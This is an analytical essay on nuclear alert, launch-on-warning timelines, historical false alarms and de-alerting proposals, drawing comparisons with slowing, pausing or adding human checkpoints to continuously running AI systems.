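# Nuclear Alert and De-alerting Compared with Always-On AI

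## What nuclear alert means and what it means for AI to be always on

Nuclear alert is the peacetime state in which crews can launch a nuclear weapon within minutes of an order. The United States and Russia have kept part of their arsenals on alert since the Cold War. For decades critics have proposed de-alerting, a reversible change to the weapons or to the procedures around them that makes a launch take longer. De-alerting is meant to give leaders more time when they may have to decide on bad information.

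People worried about the speed of artificial intelligence are drawn to much the same remedy, in the form of a delay, an automatic halt, a requirement for human approval, or a pause in training. Whether it would work for AI depends on what exactly is fast in each case. For nuclear weapons, people have worked out the timing almost to the minute.

### What puts a missile on alert

To be on alert, a nuclear warhead has to be on a missile that is ready to fly, with a crew on duty who can receive an order, check it and fire. A warhead in a storage bunker cannot be launched quickly. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how alert works in the US silo fields. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers, who keep launch keys and authentication codes in locked safes. In peacetime the missiles point at the open ocean, and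 the crews retarget them by entering the number of a strike plan. Two of the five crews are enough to launch the missiles, and nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, calls this "day-to-day alert" and rejects the critics' term, "hair-trigger". Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* traces the practice to the surprise attacks of 1941 on the Soviet Union and Pearl Harbor. Planners on both sides feared a nuclear repeat, and later a smaller strike that would kill the leadership and leave nobody to give the armed forces the order. They kept their weapons ready to guard against both. This readiness brought a lasting tension that Peter Stein and Peter Feaver named the "always/never dilemma": the weapons must always work on a valid order and never go off without one.

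Only part of the world's nuclear arsenal is on alert. The United States took its bombers off alert in 1991, and China stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), the annual count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, including 4,012 deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, all of them on ballistic missiles. That is a little over half of the deployed warheads and a little over a sixth of all warheads. Nearly all the warheads on high alert belong to Russia and the United States, with smaller numbers in France and the United Kingdom. China and India may have begun to put a few on alert occasionally.

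These estimates are getting harder to make because New START, the last treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

### Launch on warning, launch under attack, riding out an attack

Keeping nuclear forces on alert lets a president fire after sensors detect an incoming attack and before it lands, which slower forces would not allow. The common name for this is launch on warning. US officials prefer "launch under attack", and in their usage the warning should come from more than one kind of sensor. Strategic Command calls that check "dual phenomenology", according to the Nautilus Institute's study of the command's warning procedures. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines, and ground radars then detect the missiles in flight. Because the two systems work on different physical principles,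 a fault in one is unlikely to show up in the other.

The distinction is less firm than it sounds. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study required by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) treat the two phrases as loose names for a single option. They found the terms so loaded that they wrote "employ before destruction" instead. The second sensor also only checks the warning and does not prevent a launch. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under time pressure might order a launch before the radars had added any information.

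The alternative is riding out an attack, which means waiting until warheads have landed to decide whether to retaliate. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, notes that US policy allows this. Waiting gives the president and advisers more time to understand events and makes retaliation against a false alarm much less likely, but it means absorbing a nuclear strike if the alarm is true. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) published an intermediate proposal called "decide under attack", in which the president would decide while the missiles were in the air but order the response for later. Dumbacher doubts that the military would adopt it, because it might weaken deterrence and allies' confidence.

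Silo-based missiles are the reason launch on warning is tempting at all. The United States can detect missiles heading for its silos but cannot move the missiles inside them, whereas a submarine on patrol is very hard to find and a bomber can take off. Chambers and colleagues therefore conclude that time pressure would in practice fall mostly on the land-based missiles. They also record that successive administrations have kept the option of launching on warning while planning not to depend on it.

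### Where the half hour goes

A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the continental United States. The time left for judgement is what remains after a subtraction:

*decision time = flight time − detection and assessment − notification and briefing − execution*

Brown and Lewis first subtract the time US launch procedures take, which is about two minutes for a silo missile and about twelve for a submarine missile (Knight-Boyle puts the second figure nearer fifteen). That leaves 28 of the 30 minutes for a silo missile and 18 for a submarine missile, but warning and briefing must also fit within that time.

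*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), by a former missile launch officer, gives the most detailed public schedule of what would happen minute by minute after a Russian launch.

| Step | Minutes after Russian launch | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch; warning teams give a first level of confidence | 0–4 | 4 |
| Officers notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach | 4–9 | 5 |
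| The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on threat and options | 9–10 | 1 |
| The president deliberates | 10–17 | 7 |
| The president gives the order and proves his or her identity; the Pentagon transmits it | 17–20 | 3 |
| Crews check the order, target and unlock the missiles | 20–22 | 2 |
| Missiles leave the silos in a timed salvo | 22–27 | 5 |
| First Russian warheads detonate | 27–30 | |

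A full 30-minute flight would leave the president ten minutes (30 − 4 − 6 − 10). But in this schedule the first warheads arrive at minute 27, so the president has seven minutes. The five-minute salvo takes up half of the ten-minute execution time and is not included in the two-minute launch figure.

The president may not have the full seven minutes to deliberate. In Blair's schedule, radar confirms the attack between minutes 10 and 15, when the president is already supposed to be deliberating. A president who insists on waiting for this second kind of sensor has between two and seven minutes left. Blair also writes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, in both exercises and real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks them something.

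Other estimates range from two to twelve minutes. Lewis, writing alone, gives the president two to three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to establish that the attack is real. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reports that some analysts estimate less than ten. Brown and Lewis quote a figure of "at most twelve minutes". These estimates are not independent. Knight-Boyle's own "less than ten minutes" comes from the Congressional Research Service, and the figure of twelve comes from Global Zero, the disarmament group that also published Blair's timeline. They are informed reconstructions, and much of the spread probably comes from how each writer separates assessing an attack from deciding how to respond.

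According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, the protocol on paper allows enough time for every step, from detecting an attack to launching the missiles before they are destroyed. This is true of the times in the table above only if nothing goes wrong and nobody hesitates. The Carnegie Endowment warns that the haste could lead a president to fail to respond to a real attack or to respond to a false alarm.

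The schedule does not work for shorter flights. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*, Blair put the flight of a submarine-launched missile at 15 minutes. If the other steps are unchanged, that leaves 15 − 4 − 6 − 10, or minus five minutes, and leaving out the salvo only brings it to zero. Officers would no doubt skip steps and call the president sooner, but that would reduce the time for checking. Kristensen and Korda note more generally that although navies value submarines for being hard to destroy, modern missiles on submarines near another country's coast can strike far sooner than land-based ones. Stealthy cruise missiles could be worse still, since Blair says they would probably go undetected all the way to the target.

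The time pressure has little to do with the US submarines. In Blair's account, they start firing at minutes 35 to 40, after Russian warheads have begun to land, and the bombers release their weapons 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch. The pressure comes from the need to launch the silo missiles before they are hit and, in a strike aimed at Washington, to give the order before losing the people and communications needed to give it.

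### AI in continuous use

Always-on deployment means keeping AI in continuous use. Training produces a model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers. The company or its customers then load copies of the model onto servers and run them day and night. A model is useful only when it runs, whereas under the theory of deterrence, a missile that stays in its silo for fifty years has done its job.

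The central difference between the two technologies is that nuclear alert is readiness for a use that has not happened, while a running AI system is already in use. Nuclear weapons are arguably in daily use as well, since they deter daily. Chambers and colleagues argue that a visible ability to respond promptly complicates an adversary's planning long before any war. But that effect comes from readiness, and the launch, which de-alerting would slow down, has not taken place. Adding a day to the launch sequence may affect deterrence, but it interrupts no service on an ordinary morning, whereas adding a day to a running AI system's response makes the next person who needs it wait.

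"Slowing AI down" can refer to four different activities, and a delay has a different effect on each.

A model serving users answers requests with text, images or code, usually within seconds. The operator can cap the number of requests, delay replies, restrict who has access or withdraw the model. Delaying replies achieves the least, because a reply has no consequence until a person acts on it, and that person can already take as long as they like to check it.

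An agent acting through tools is a model in a loop. The model produces a command, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model produces the next command. An agent repairing a fault in a program might read files, edit one, run the tests and try again many times, while the person who set the task sees only the end. A delay is useful between the command and its execution, and so is a human checkpoint, where nothing further happens until a person approves. The choice of which commands must wait matters a good deal, because reading a file harms nobody but a payment to a stranger or a deleted archive may be as hard to reverse as a missile launch.

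An automated decision chain runs from data to action, with software performing most or all of the steps. Examples include a bank's system that blocks suspicious payments and a military system that merges sensor feeds and proposes targets. Such a chain may contain a modern AI model or only old-fashioned rules. It is the closest parallel to the nuclear launch sequence, which is also a chain, running from satellite to silo with people at several links. In both, the time a person has to think is the total time available minus the time taken by machines and messages. The Soviet Union partly automated its launch sequence with Perimeter, deployed in 1985, which Brown and Lewis describe as a semi-automatic system in which special rockets would broadcast the launch order to any missiles that had survived an attack.

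Outsiders cannot easily tell how much nuclear forces use AI. Kristensen and Korda write that it now contributes to many command and communication systems, but they assume it mainly does support work, such as predicting maintenance and running training simulators, and is kept away from targeting and launch authority. Dumbacher worked on the 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans would keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. She thinks the American modernisation programme is more likely to use advanced automation in planning, merging intelligence and early warning. Her main concern is that inaccurate information could enter the system. If she is right, a person could still make the final decision but base it on information that software had assembled.

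Companies take months to train and release new models, and that pace is a separate problem from how fast deployed models act. Its nuclear counterpart is building new weapons. Sentinel, the missile meant to replace America's silo-based Minuteman III, is at least four years late, according to Kristensen and Korda, and the Minuteman III will stay in service until at least 2050. The delay has not lengthened the two minutes that a Minuteman crew needs to launch. Similarly, when a company postpones its next model, the current one keeps answering requests, and the agents and decision chains built on it run as fast as before.

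## The case for taking missiles off alert, and the measures proposed

Advocates of de-alerting believe that a mistaken launch is now more likely to start a nuclear war than the surprise attack that alert is meant to deter. Later advocates have mostly kept the form of the argument that Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel made in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997). They wrote that planners in Washington and Moscow wanted to be able to respond to a first strike by destroying thousands of targets, including the enemy's silos and command posts. Missiles in silos can contribute only if they are launched before the enemy's warheads arrive. Both countries therefore prepared to launch on warning, and each country's preparations gave the other a reason to continue its own.

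Advocates worry about mistaken, accidental and unauthorised launches. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016) defines each separately. A mistaken launch is one that a president orders because of a false warning. An accidental launch results from a fault such as a computer error. An unauthorised launch is a deliberate act by an insider or a hacker without a presidential order.

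In 1997 Blair and colleagues feared all of these in Russia, where only a third of the modern warning radars worked and thieves had tried to dig up military communications cables for their copper. They also recalled the coup attempt of August 1991, when the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff held the power to launch for three days. That account is nearly thirty years old, and later advocates have relied more on two other dangers, haste and hacking.

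General Lee Butler, who commanded US strategic nuclear forces in the early 1990s, believed that planners had built a procedure that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned in 2002 of a catastrophe "made from too little information and too little time". *De-Alerting and Stabilizing the World's Nuclear Force Postures* (2015), the report of a Global Zero commission, raises the risk of hacking, since a missile on alert fires when it receives a short stream of computer signals. It argues that if nobody can fully assess the threat of a cyberattack, it is prudent to keep missiles in a state where such signals have no effect. Equipment can also fail without an attack. In October 2010 a badly installed circuit card cut off a launch centre in Wyoming from 50 missiles for nearly an hour. Blair said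 at the time that the underground crews had lost the ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch.

The argument also requires that de-alerting not weaken deterrence much, and here advocates rely on submarines. Under the 1997 plan, the United States would still have had six submarines at sea that Russia could not find, carrying up to 576 warheads. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the submarines would deter rational Russian leaders whatever the state of the silos, and that irrational leaders would not be deterred by missiles on alert either. This leaves out a leader who is rational but wrong, for instance about whether an order to retaliate would reach the submarines.

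Advocates disagree about whether the United States should act first. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants it to take its silo missiles off alert without waiting for Russia. Blair and colleagues also wanted the United States to start, but they expected Russia to follow and listed steps it could take. The 2015 commission, led by the retired general James Cartwright, preferred an agreement between the two countries. According to Global Zero's summary of the commission's plan, both would drop launch on warning immediately, take 20% of their forces off alert within a year and the rest within ten years, and then seek a similar commitment from every other nuclear-armed state.

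### The false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995

American warning officers were used to doubtful signals. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 78 conferences in 1979 on signals that might have meant a threat to North America, and 69 in the first half of 1980. In those eighteen months, officers took four cases to the next level, a "threat assessment conference", which includes officials as senior as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. One of the four was a real Soviet training launch. Nobody had ever called a conference at the highest level, which includes the president.

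On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning headquarters, showed a full-scale Soviet attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a pattern unmistakable to the operators, with missiles heading for command centres, bombers and silos. Screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed the same attack. Officers notified the missile crews, and bombers prepared for take-off. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. After six minutes, officers contacted the radar stations and learned that the radars had detected nothing.

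The Union of Concerned Scientists blames the false alarm on a technician who loaded a training tape into a live computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, corrects this account. Software for simulating an attack had somehow moved from a test into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

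During one of these alarms, an aide called and woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to say that Soviet missiles were on their way. According to the Arms Control Association, Brzezinski was one minute from calling Carter to recommend immediate retaliation when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive dates the call to Brzezinski to November 1979, but the date is disputed, and it may have been June 1980.

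At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but the duty controller sent the bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later a display at the Pentagon showed missiles launched from submarines. Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern an attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving different numbers.

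Hart and Goldwater traced the fault to a chip in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The chip had begun randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 6 June, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the error, and the false warning recurred. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers kept this second alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference, although some bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD later changed the test message so that it no longer looked like a warning.

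The two senators concluded that the United States had not been at all close to nuclear war, because people had correctly recognized the machines' errors. Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave Carter much the same assurance but added that an unrelated fault might one day cause another false alert. According to the National Security Archive, he also had to report that the suspect 46-cent chip did not fail again in tests.

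The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is harder to count as a success for the system. A newly installed satellite system signalled that five American missiles were in flight. Relations with the United States were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had only minutes to decide. The satellite appeared to be working properly, so the procedure was to report an attack. He reported a false alarm instead, without knowing whether he was right. He acted partly on instinct and partly because he thought the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. Investigators later found that sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had caused the alarm.

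On 25 January 1995 a rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights rose off the coast of Norway. Norway had told Russia about it weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the Russian radar crews. To them, the rocket's speed and altitude resembled those of a Trident, an American submarine missile, and as its stages separated it began to look like several missiles. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin, who conferred with his advisers while holding the briefcase from which he could order a launch. Blair and colleagues write that the doubt lasted about eight minutes, until tracking showed that the rocket was heading out to sea, only a few minutes before the deadline for a response. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that Russian satellites showed no other launches.

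In 1979 and 1980 an independent set of sensors showed that the alarms were false, which is how the American system is supposed to work. In 1995 the crews had just enough time to track the rocket. Petrov had neither a second source nor time to wait for one. Advocates also point out that relations were fairly relaxed in 1979 and 1995, so officers were inclined to doubt what they saw. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan within months of the 1979 alarm, and officers might have found the same warning more believable then.

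### What a small risk adds up to

Advocates often turn this history into a probability. If serious false alarms arrive at a steady rate, and each has the same independent chance of leading to a launch, then

*chance of at least one launch = 1 − exp(−rate × chance × years)*

For example, if there were one serious false alarm a year and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a launch, the expected number of launches over 50 years would be 1 × 0.001 × 50 = 0.05. The chance of at least one launch would be 1 − exp(−0.05), or about 4.9%.

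Some evidence supports the rate of false alarms. The senators' figures include three in eighteen months that went as far as a threat assessment conference, or two a year in what was probably a bad period. Nobody knows the chance per alarm, which is assumed here to be 1 in 1,000. If it is 1 in 100, the probability over 50 years rises to 39%, and if it is 1 in 10,000, the probability falls to 0.5%.

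The absence of a launch so far does little to narrow down the chance that an alarm leads to one. Fifty alarms would pass without a launch 95% of the time if that chance were 1 in 1,000, and still about 61% of the time if it were 1 in 100. Science for Peace, a campaign group, starts from a 1% risk per year and compares 30 years of it to slightly more than one pull of the trigger at Russian roulette. The risk over 30 years would be 26%, compared with 17% for one pull of the trigger. Nobody has measured the 1% yearly risk either.

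The Union of Concerned Scientists cites the space shuttle as a reason to distrust low official estimates of risk. Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA managers put the chance of a catastrophic accident at about 1 in 100,000, while their engineers thought it was nearer 1 in 100. The program eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The comparison is a fair warning about institutions, but it can't be used to estimate the risk from nuclear weapons, because NASA's estimates could eventually be checked against actual accidents.

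The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful, since officers will believe a warning more readily in a crisis. If 49 of the 50 alarms fall in calm years, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 each, and one falls in a crisis, with a chance of 1 in 20, the total is again about 5%, but about nine-tenths of it comes from the crisis alarm. If the real risk is similarly concentrated, taking missiles off alert in quiet years and restoring them in a crisis would achieve very little. This is why the Union of Concerned Scientists insists that the missiles stay off alert during a crisis as well.

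### The physical measures

Some steps that sound like de-alerting add almost no time to a launch. In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but crews can reload a target within seconds, and a Russian missile launched without one would revert to its wartime target.

The measures in the table would take far longer to undo. Most of the estimates come from Blair's *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, his 1997 article with Feiveson and von Hippel, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Method for Taking Nuclear Missiles Off Hair-Trigger Alert*.

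| Measure | Time needed to restore the force |
|---|---|
| Disable the launchers of truck-mounted missiles | At least a few hours |
| Open the safety switches in 450 silos | Half a day to several days |
| Keep submarines at sea on "modified alert" | About 18 hours |
| Leave inverters off submarine launch tubes | About 24 hours |
| Store warheads in silos or tubes next to their missiles | Days to weeks |
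| Remove warheads from silo missiles to storage | Weeks |
| Move all warheads to central depots | Weeks to months |

**Safety switches.** Every Minuteman silo has a switch that protects maintenance workers. "Safing" the missile opens a circuit so that a launch command cannot ignite the first-stage motor, but the launch crew several miles away can still monitor the missile. To de-alert the missile, workers would pin the switch in the safe position and leave. To re-alert it, a team would have to drive to the silo and climb down. The times in the table are for the whole force, and the first few missiles would presumably be ready much sooner. The switch costs nothing because it is already installed, but other countries cannot check its position by satellite.

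**Soil and heavy objects.** Brown and Lewis list a proposal to cover silos with several metres of soil. *From Nuclear Deterrence to Mutual Safety*, a June 1997 article, similarly proposes putting heavy objects on the lids and removing the explosive charges that blow the lids open before a launch. For Russian silos, Blair and colleagues suggested removing the gas generator that lifts the lid, so that opening it would take a large crane. None of these sources estimates how long it would take to reverse these steps. That would depend on how quickly crews could bring in machinery, which satellites would have a good chance of seeing.

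Blair proposes sending Trident submarines on patrol without inverters, the electronic devices that the US Navy installs on their launch tubes. In 1997 about half the American submarines at sea were already on "modified alert" while they travelled to their launch stations, and their crews needed about 18 hours to remove flood plates from the tubes and complete the other tasks required for full alert. Global Zero proposed in 2018 to keep the submarines at 24 to 72 hours' readiness. A president has little reason to hurry the launch of missiles that an enemy cannot find, so these measures would mainly reassure Russia, which would have the least warning of an attack from nearby submarines. But Russia would have trouble confirming the measures, because neither country can inspect the other's submarines at sea without elaborate arrangements.

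**Guidance units and other parts.** A missile cannot find its target without its guidance unit. Under the 1997 proposals, the United States would have removed the guidance units from its MX missiles, a type since retired, and stored the units in the silos. American submarine crews could have done the same on board, but Russian crews could not, because they cannot reach their missiles from inside the vessel. Russian experts were considering removing the battery that powers the guidance system in flight. Brown and Lewis also list removing the bottles of tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts a warhead's explosion. Their list does not include times for refitting parts. Blair and colleagues suggested electronic seals that inspectors could read by satellite to confirm that nobody had put a part back.

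Removing the warheads from the missiles is the most thorough measure. Satellites could detect the work in progress, and inspectors could confirm that the missiles were unarmed. Russian experts objected in 1997 that they had nowhere to store so many warheads. Blair later designed a version in which 225 silos would hold unarmed Minuteman missiles and 225 neighbouring silos would hold their warheads, with a similar arrangement of tubes on submarines. He calculated that this would leave each country a reserve of 500 warheads, spread widely enough to survive an attack.

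He is more cautious about central depots. A few depots full of warheads make an attractive target, and a country that secretly kept a handful of weapons could destroy much of the other side's arsenal. Moving warheads to depots is easier to verify than setting a safety switch, but a verification mistake would be far more dangerous.

### Why a longer delay does not give the president more minutes

Under any of these measures, Russian missiles would still arrive half an hour after launch. A short delay in the US launch procedure would therefore make matters worse by cutting the president's time to decide. In Blair's schedule, the president can deliberate for seven minutes and still launch the silo missiles before they are hit. Adding five minutes to the procedure would leave only two. If the added delay were longer than seven minutes, the missiles could not leave in time however quickly the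 president decided.

A delay of half a day is well past that point, so a country could no longer launch on warning and would have to ride out the attack. Deciding within seven minutes would no longer save anything. If the alarm was real, the country would lose most of its silo missiles, and it could retaliate only if the people and communications needed to give the order survived. Blair accepts this, and hopes de-alerting would push governments to protect those people and communications better.

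Brown and Lewis would start by changing the president's instructions to the armed forces rather than the missiles themselves. They call the physical approach "lengthening the fuse" and their own "putting time on the clock." The president would stop requiring the military to be able to respond promptly and instead require several options, all of which assume that US forces wait days or longer before any retaliation. The forces would train on that assumption, and planners would have to be able to draw up new options to fit the actual attack. Some weapons, especially submarines, would remain on alert, but their purpose would be to give the president time to confirm the size and origin of an attack.

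Changing the guidance is attractive partly because it avoids the usual objection to physical measures, that rivals might race to re-alert in a crisis. But it leaves the missiles wired and ready, so it does nothing to prevent an accidental or unauthorised launch. Other governments could not see the change, and a later president could reverse it. Blair, who also favours dropping prompt launches from the war plans, concedes that such changes are hard to verify, though he thinks it would take many days to return to the old procedures. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants both pinned switches and new war plans. That seems sounder, because pinning the switches alone would leave the United States with a war plan that calls for missiles it cannot fire in time.

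### Airborne alert and the stand-down of 1991

The United States has reduced the readiness of its nuclear forces before. In 1958 Strategic Air Command began keeping part of its bomber force in the air at all times, and from 1961 nuclear-armed bombers flew around the clock so that no attack could catch them all on the ground. Unlike missiles in silos, the bombers had to keep flying to protect the deterrent, and every hour of flying risked an accident.

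Bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed repeatedly. One collided with a refueling plane over Kentucky in 1959. Another broke up over North Carolina in January 1961 and dropped two thermonuclear bombs near Goldsboro. Neither bomb exploded, but several safety devices failed, and Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, said an explosion was avoided by "the failure of two wires to cross". A third bomber ran out of fuel over California that March, and a fourth collided with a refueling plane off the coast of Spain in 1966. In January 1968, a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs caught fire and crashed near Thule, Greenland. The bombs' conventional explosives detonated and scattered plutonium around the wreck.

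The Air Force ended airborne alert that year. It could do so because its radars by then gave at least 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, enough time for bombers waiting on a runway to get away. The bombers stayed on alert on the ground, and this safer arrangement depended on the warning system working.

The stand-down of September 1991 went further. The Soviet Union was breaking up after the August coup attempt, and President George H. W. Bush, on General Butler's advice, ordered all American bombers off alert. Crews put the bombers' weapons in storage, so a bomber would need up to 24 hours to be ready instead of 15 minutes. Bush also ended the alert of 450 Minuteman II missiles and of the missiles on ten submarines. Maintenance teams safed the Minutemen within two days, using the same switches that advocates want to use now. A week later the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, replied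 by deactivating more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines and promising to keep his bombers at low readiness.

So de-alerting on a large scale is practical and quick, and the other side may reciprocate without a treaty. The precedent is weaker evidence that governments are willing to do it. The United States was already due to scrap the missiles Bush stood down, under an arms-control treaty signed that summer, and bombers are too slow to create the time pressure that worries advocates. The newer Minuteman III missiles do create that pressure, and they stayed on alert.

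### Where the proposals stand in 2026

US and Russian missiles are still on alert. George W. Bush, as a candidate in 2000, and Barack Obama, in 2007, both spoke of taking missiles off hair-trigger status, but neither did so as president. Obama's 2013 guidance told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it. If the United States and Russia had adopted Global Zero's timetable when it appeared in 2015, they would have finished taking their missiles off alert by 2025. At the 2015 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a working paper circulated by the United Nations (2015) asked the nuclear powers for lower alert levels and yearly reports on readiness. In September 2025, the US Air Force closed a first Minuteman silo to prepare for the replacement missile but stressed that it would keep 400 missiles on alert,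 according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force takes first Minuteman III silo offline, in milestone towards Sentinel* (2025).

Verification has become harder as well. Blair and colleagues had counted on inspections under the START treaties to confirm that missiles were off alert. The last of those treaties has lapsed, and Gebara (2026), testifying for the Air Force, told Congress that the two countries had no formal nuclear arms-control agreement for the first time in over 50 years. That leaves steps one country can take alone, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Solutions* still lists de-alerting among them. The page wrongly puts 800 missiles on alert in the American heartland, a number closer to the total of US warheads on alert, including those on submarines.

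Nunn is also still campaigning, but for a more modest goal. He was one of the conveners of the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), a statement that five organisations issued in February. Its signatories include a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a former head of Pakistan's army and a former commander of India's nuclear forces. They want every nuclear-armed country to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use, for example through an internal "fail-safe" review. They list cyberattacks and the use of AI in warning and decision-making among the new dangers. They also urged the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to endorse the idea jointly around the treaty's review conference in April 2026.

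The statement does not call for de-alerting. Its signatories stress that reviews need no negotiation, treaty or verification, which makes them easier to agree to while relations are bad. A review might lead a government to lengthen its launch procedures, but it could equally lead to better locks and software on missiles that remain ready to fire. The United States began a review of this kind in December 1990, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up a committee to examine the safeguards in its nuclear command system. The committee had to consider both how to prevent unauthorised use and how to ensure that a valid order would get through in time.

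## The case for keeping missiles ready to launch

Defenders of nuclear alert start from the second half of the Cheney committee's task, which is to get a valid order through in time. An enemy considering a first strike has to believe that enough American weapons would survive to make the strike pointless. *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish, 1998), a paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, lists several ways to ensure this. A country can spread its weapons over different kinds of launcher, harden its silos, hide its launchers or keep them ready to fire. Readiness matters most for missiles in silos, because they cannot move.

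Defenders therefore think that existing safeguards already prevent the mistakes critics worry about, and that taking missiles off alert would make a deliberate attack more likely, especially in a crisis.

### The objection to "hair-trigger"

Strategic Command complained in an email to Arms Control Today, published as *Text of Nov. 28 E-mail from Strategic Command* (2007), that the phrase "hair trigger" ignores the safeguards, deliberate actions and procedures that a launch requires. Only the president can order a launch, and at least two people have to take part at each step (three in Russia, according to Bailey and Barish). The weapons also have codes or mechanical locks. Deaile and Mauroni add in *The Need for Nuclear Alerts* (2015) that nobody knows all the codes, which limits what an insider could do.

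These safeguards are meant to prevent accidental and unauthorised launches, but they would not prevent a mistaken one, because the president's order would be valid. Lewis (2007) mocked an official answer that defined hair-trigger alert as any status allowing a launch without stringent safeguards. By that definition, American forces could never be on hair-trigger alert, however little time the president had to decide. In a reply published on Arms Control Wonk (2007), Blair argued that the deadlines gave the whole system "a hair-trigger quality".

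Defenders answer that a president does not have to launch quickly just because he can. Strategic Command said that the president did not face a "use or lose" choice, since submarines could still deliver an overwhelming response if the silo missiles were destroyed. Deaile and Mauroni likewise say that a president in doubt can wait. The Defense Science Board (1998), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, thought that critics who feared an ill-considered launch were really expressing distrust of the president, which de-alerting would not solve. The Board's argument is fair when applied to a reckless president, but less convincing for a careful one whose advisers have a minute to brief him on a warning that looks real.

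The safety claims are also unevenly supported. Bailey and Barish write flatly that neither American nor Russian weapons can be fired accidentally, and they mention that some observers considered the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995 an example of the system working. But their evidence on Russia is too weak for so strong a claim. They rely largely on assurances from Russian generals and on General Eugene Habiger, the head of US Strategic Command, who toured Russian storage sites in 1998 and called their security "excellent". Bailey and Barish also report that Russia's defence minister, Igor Rodionov, warned in February 1997 that a lack of money might soon make the missiles uncontrollable. Senior officials contradicted him immediately, and by March he was calling the forces reliable.

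### The race to re-alert

The defenders' main argument concerns what happens after de-alerting, when a crisis tempts governments to undo it. Suppose two countries have taken their missiles off alert. Country A can restore its force in 1 hour and country B needs 24. If both start at the same moment,

*window = 24 − 1 = 23 hours*

For those 23 hours, A can launch its missiles while B cannot launch the ones it is restoring. A strike at hour 2 would hit those missiles in their silos. By hour 24 B could launch them, so if A's leaders think war is coming anyway, they have a reason to attack early.

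B's leaders can do the same arithmetic. To be ready when A is, they would have to start 23 hours before A does, while the crisis is still mild. But that would look like preparation for war. If A notices after *d* hours and starts restoring its own missiles at once, A is ready at hour *d* + 1 and

*window = 24 − (d + 1) = 23 − d*

If A notices after ten hours, it still has 13 hours to strike. B can deny A any time to strike only by working unnoticed for 23 hours, so B has a reason to work in secret. A knows this, so it has a reason to react to rumours.

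This can happen even if neither country wants a war. The scores below are invented, but they rank the outcomes for B, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), in the order defenders have in mind.

| | A stays off alert | A restores its missiles |
|---|---|---|
| **B stays off alert** | 4 | 1 |
| **B restores its missiles** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be B's estimate of the chance that A stays off alert. Staying off alert is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to B, and returning to alert is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Staying off alert is better only if *p* is more than 1/2. If B thinks A will probably return its missiles to alert, B does the same, even though it would prefer that neither did. AI companies that paused training together would similarly worry about who might restart first.

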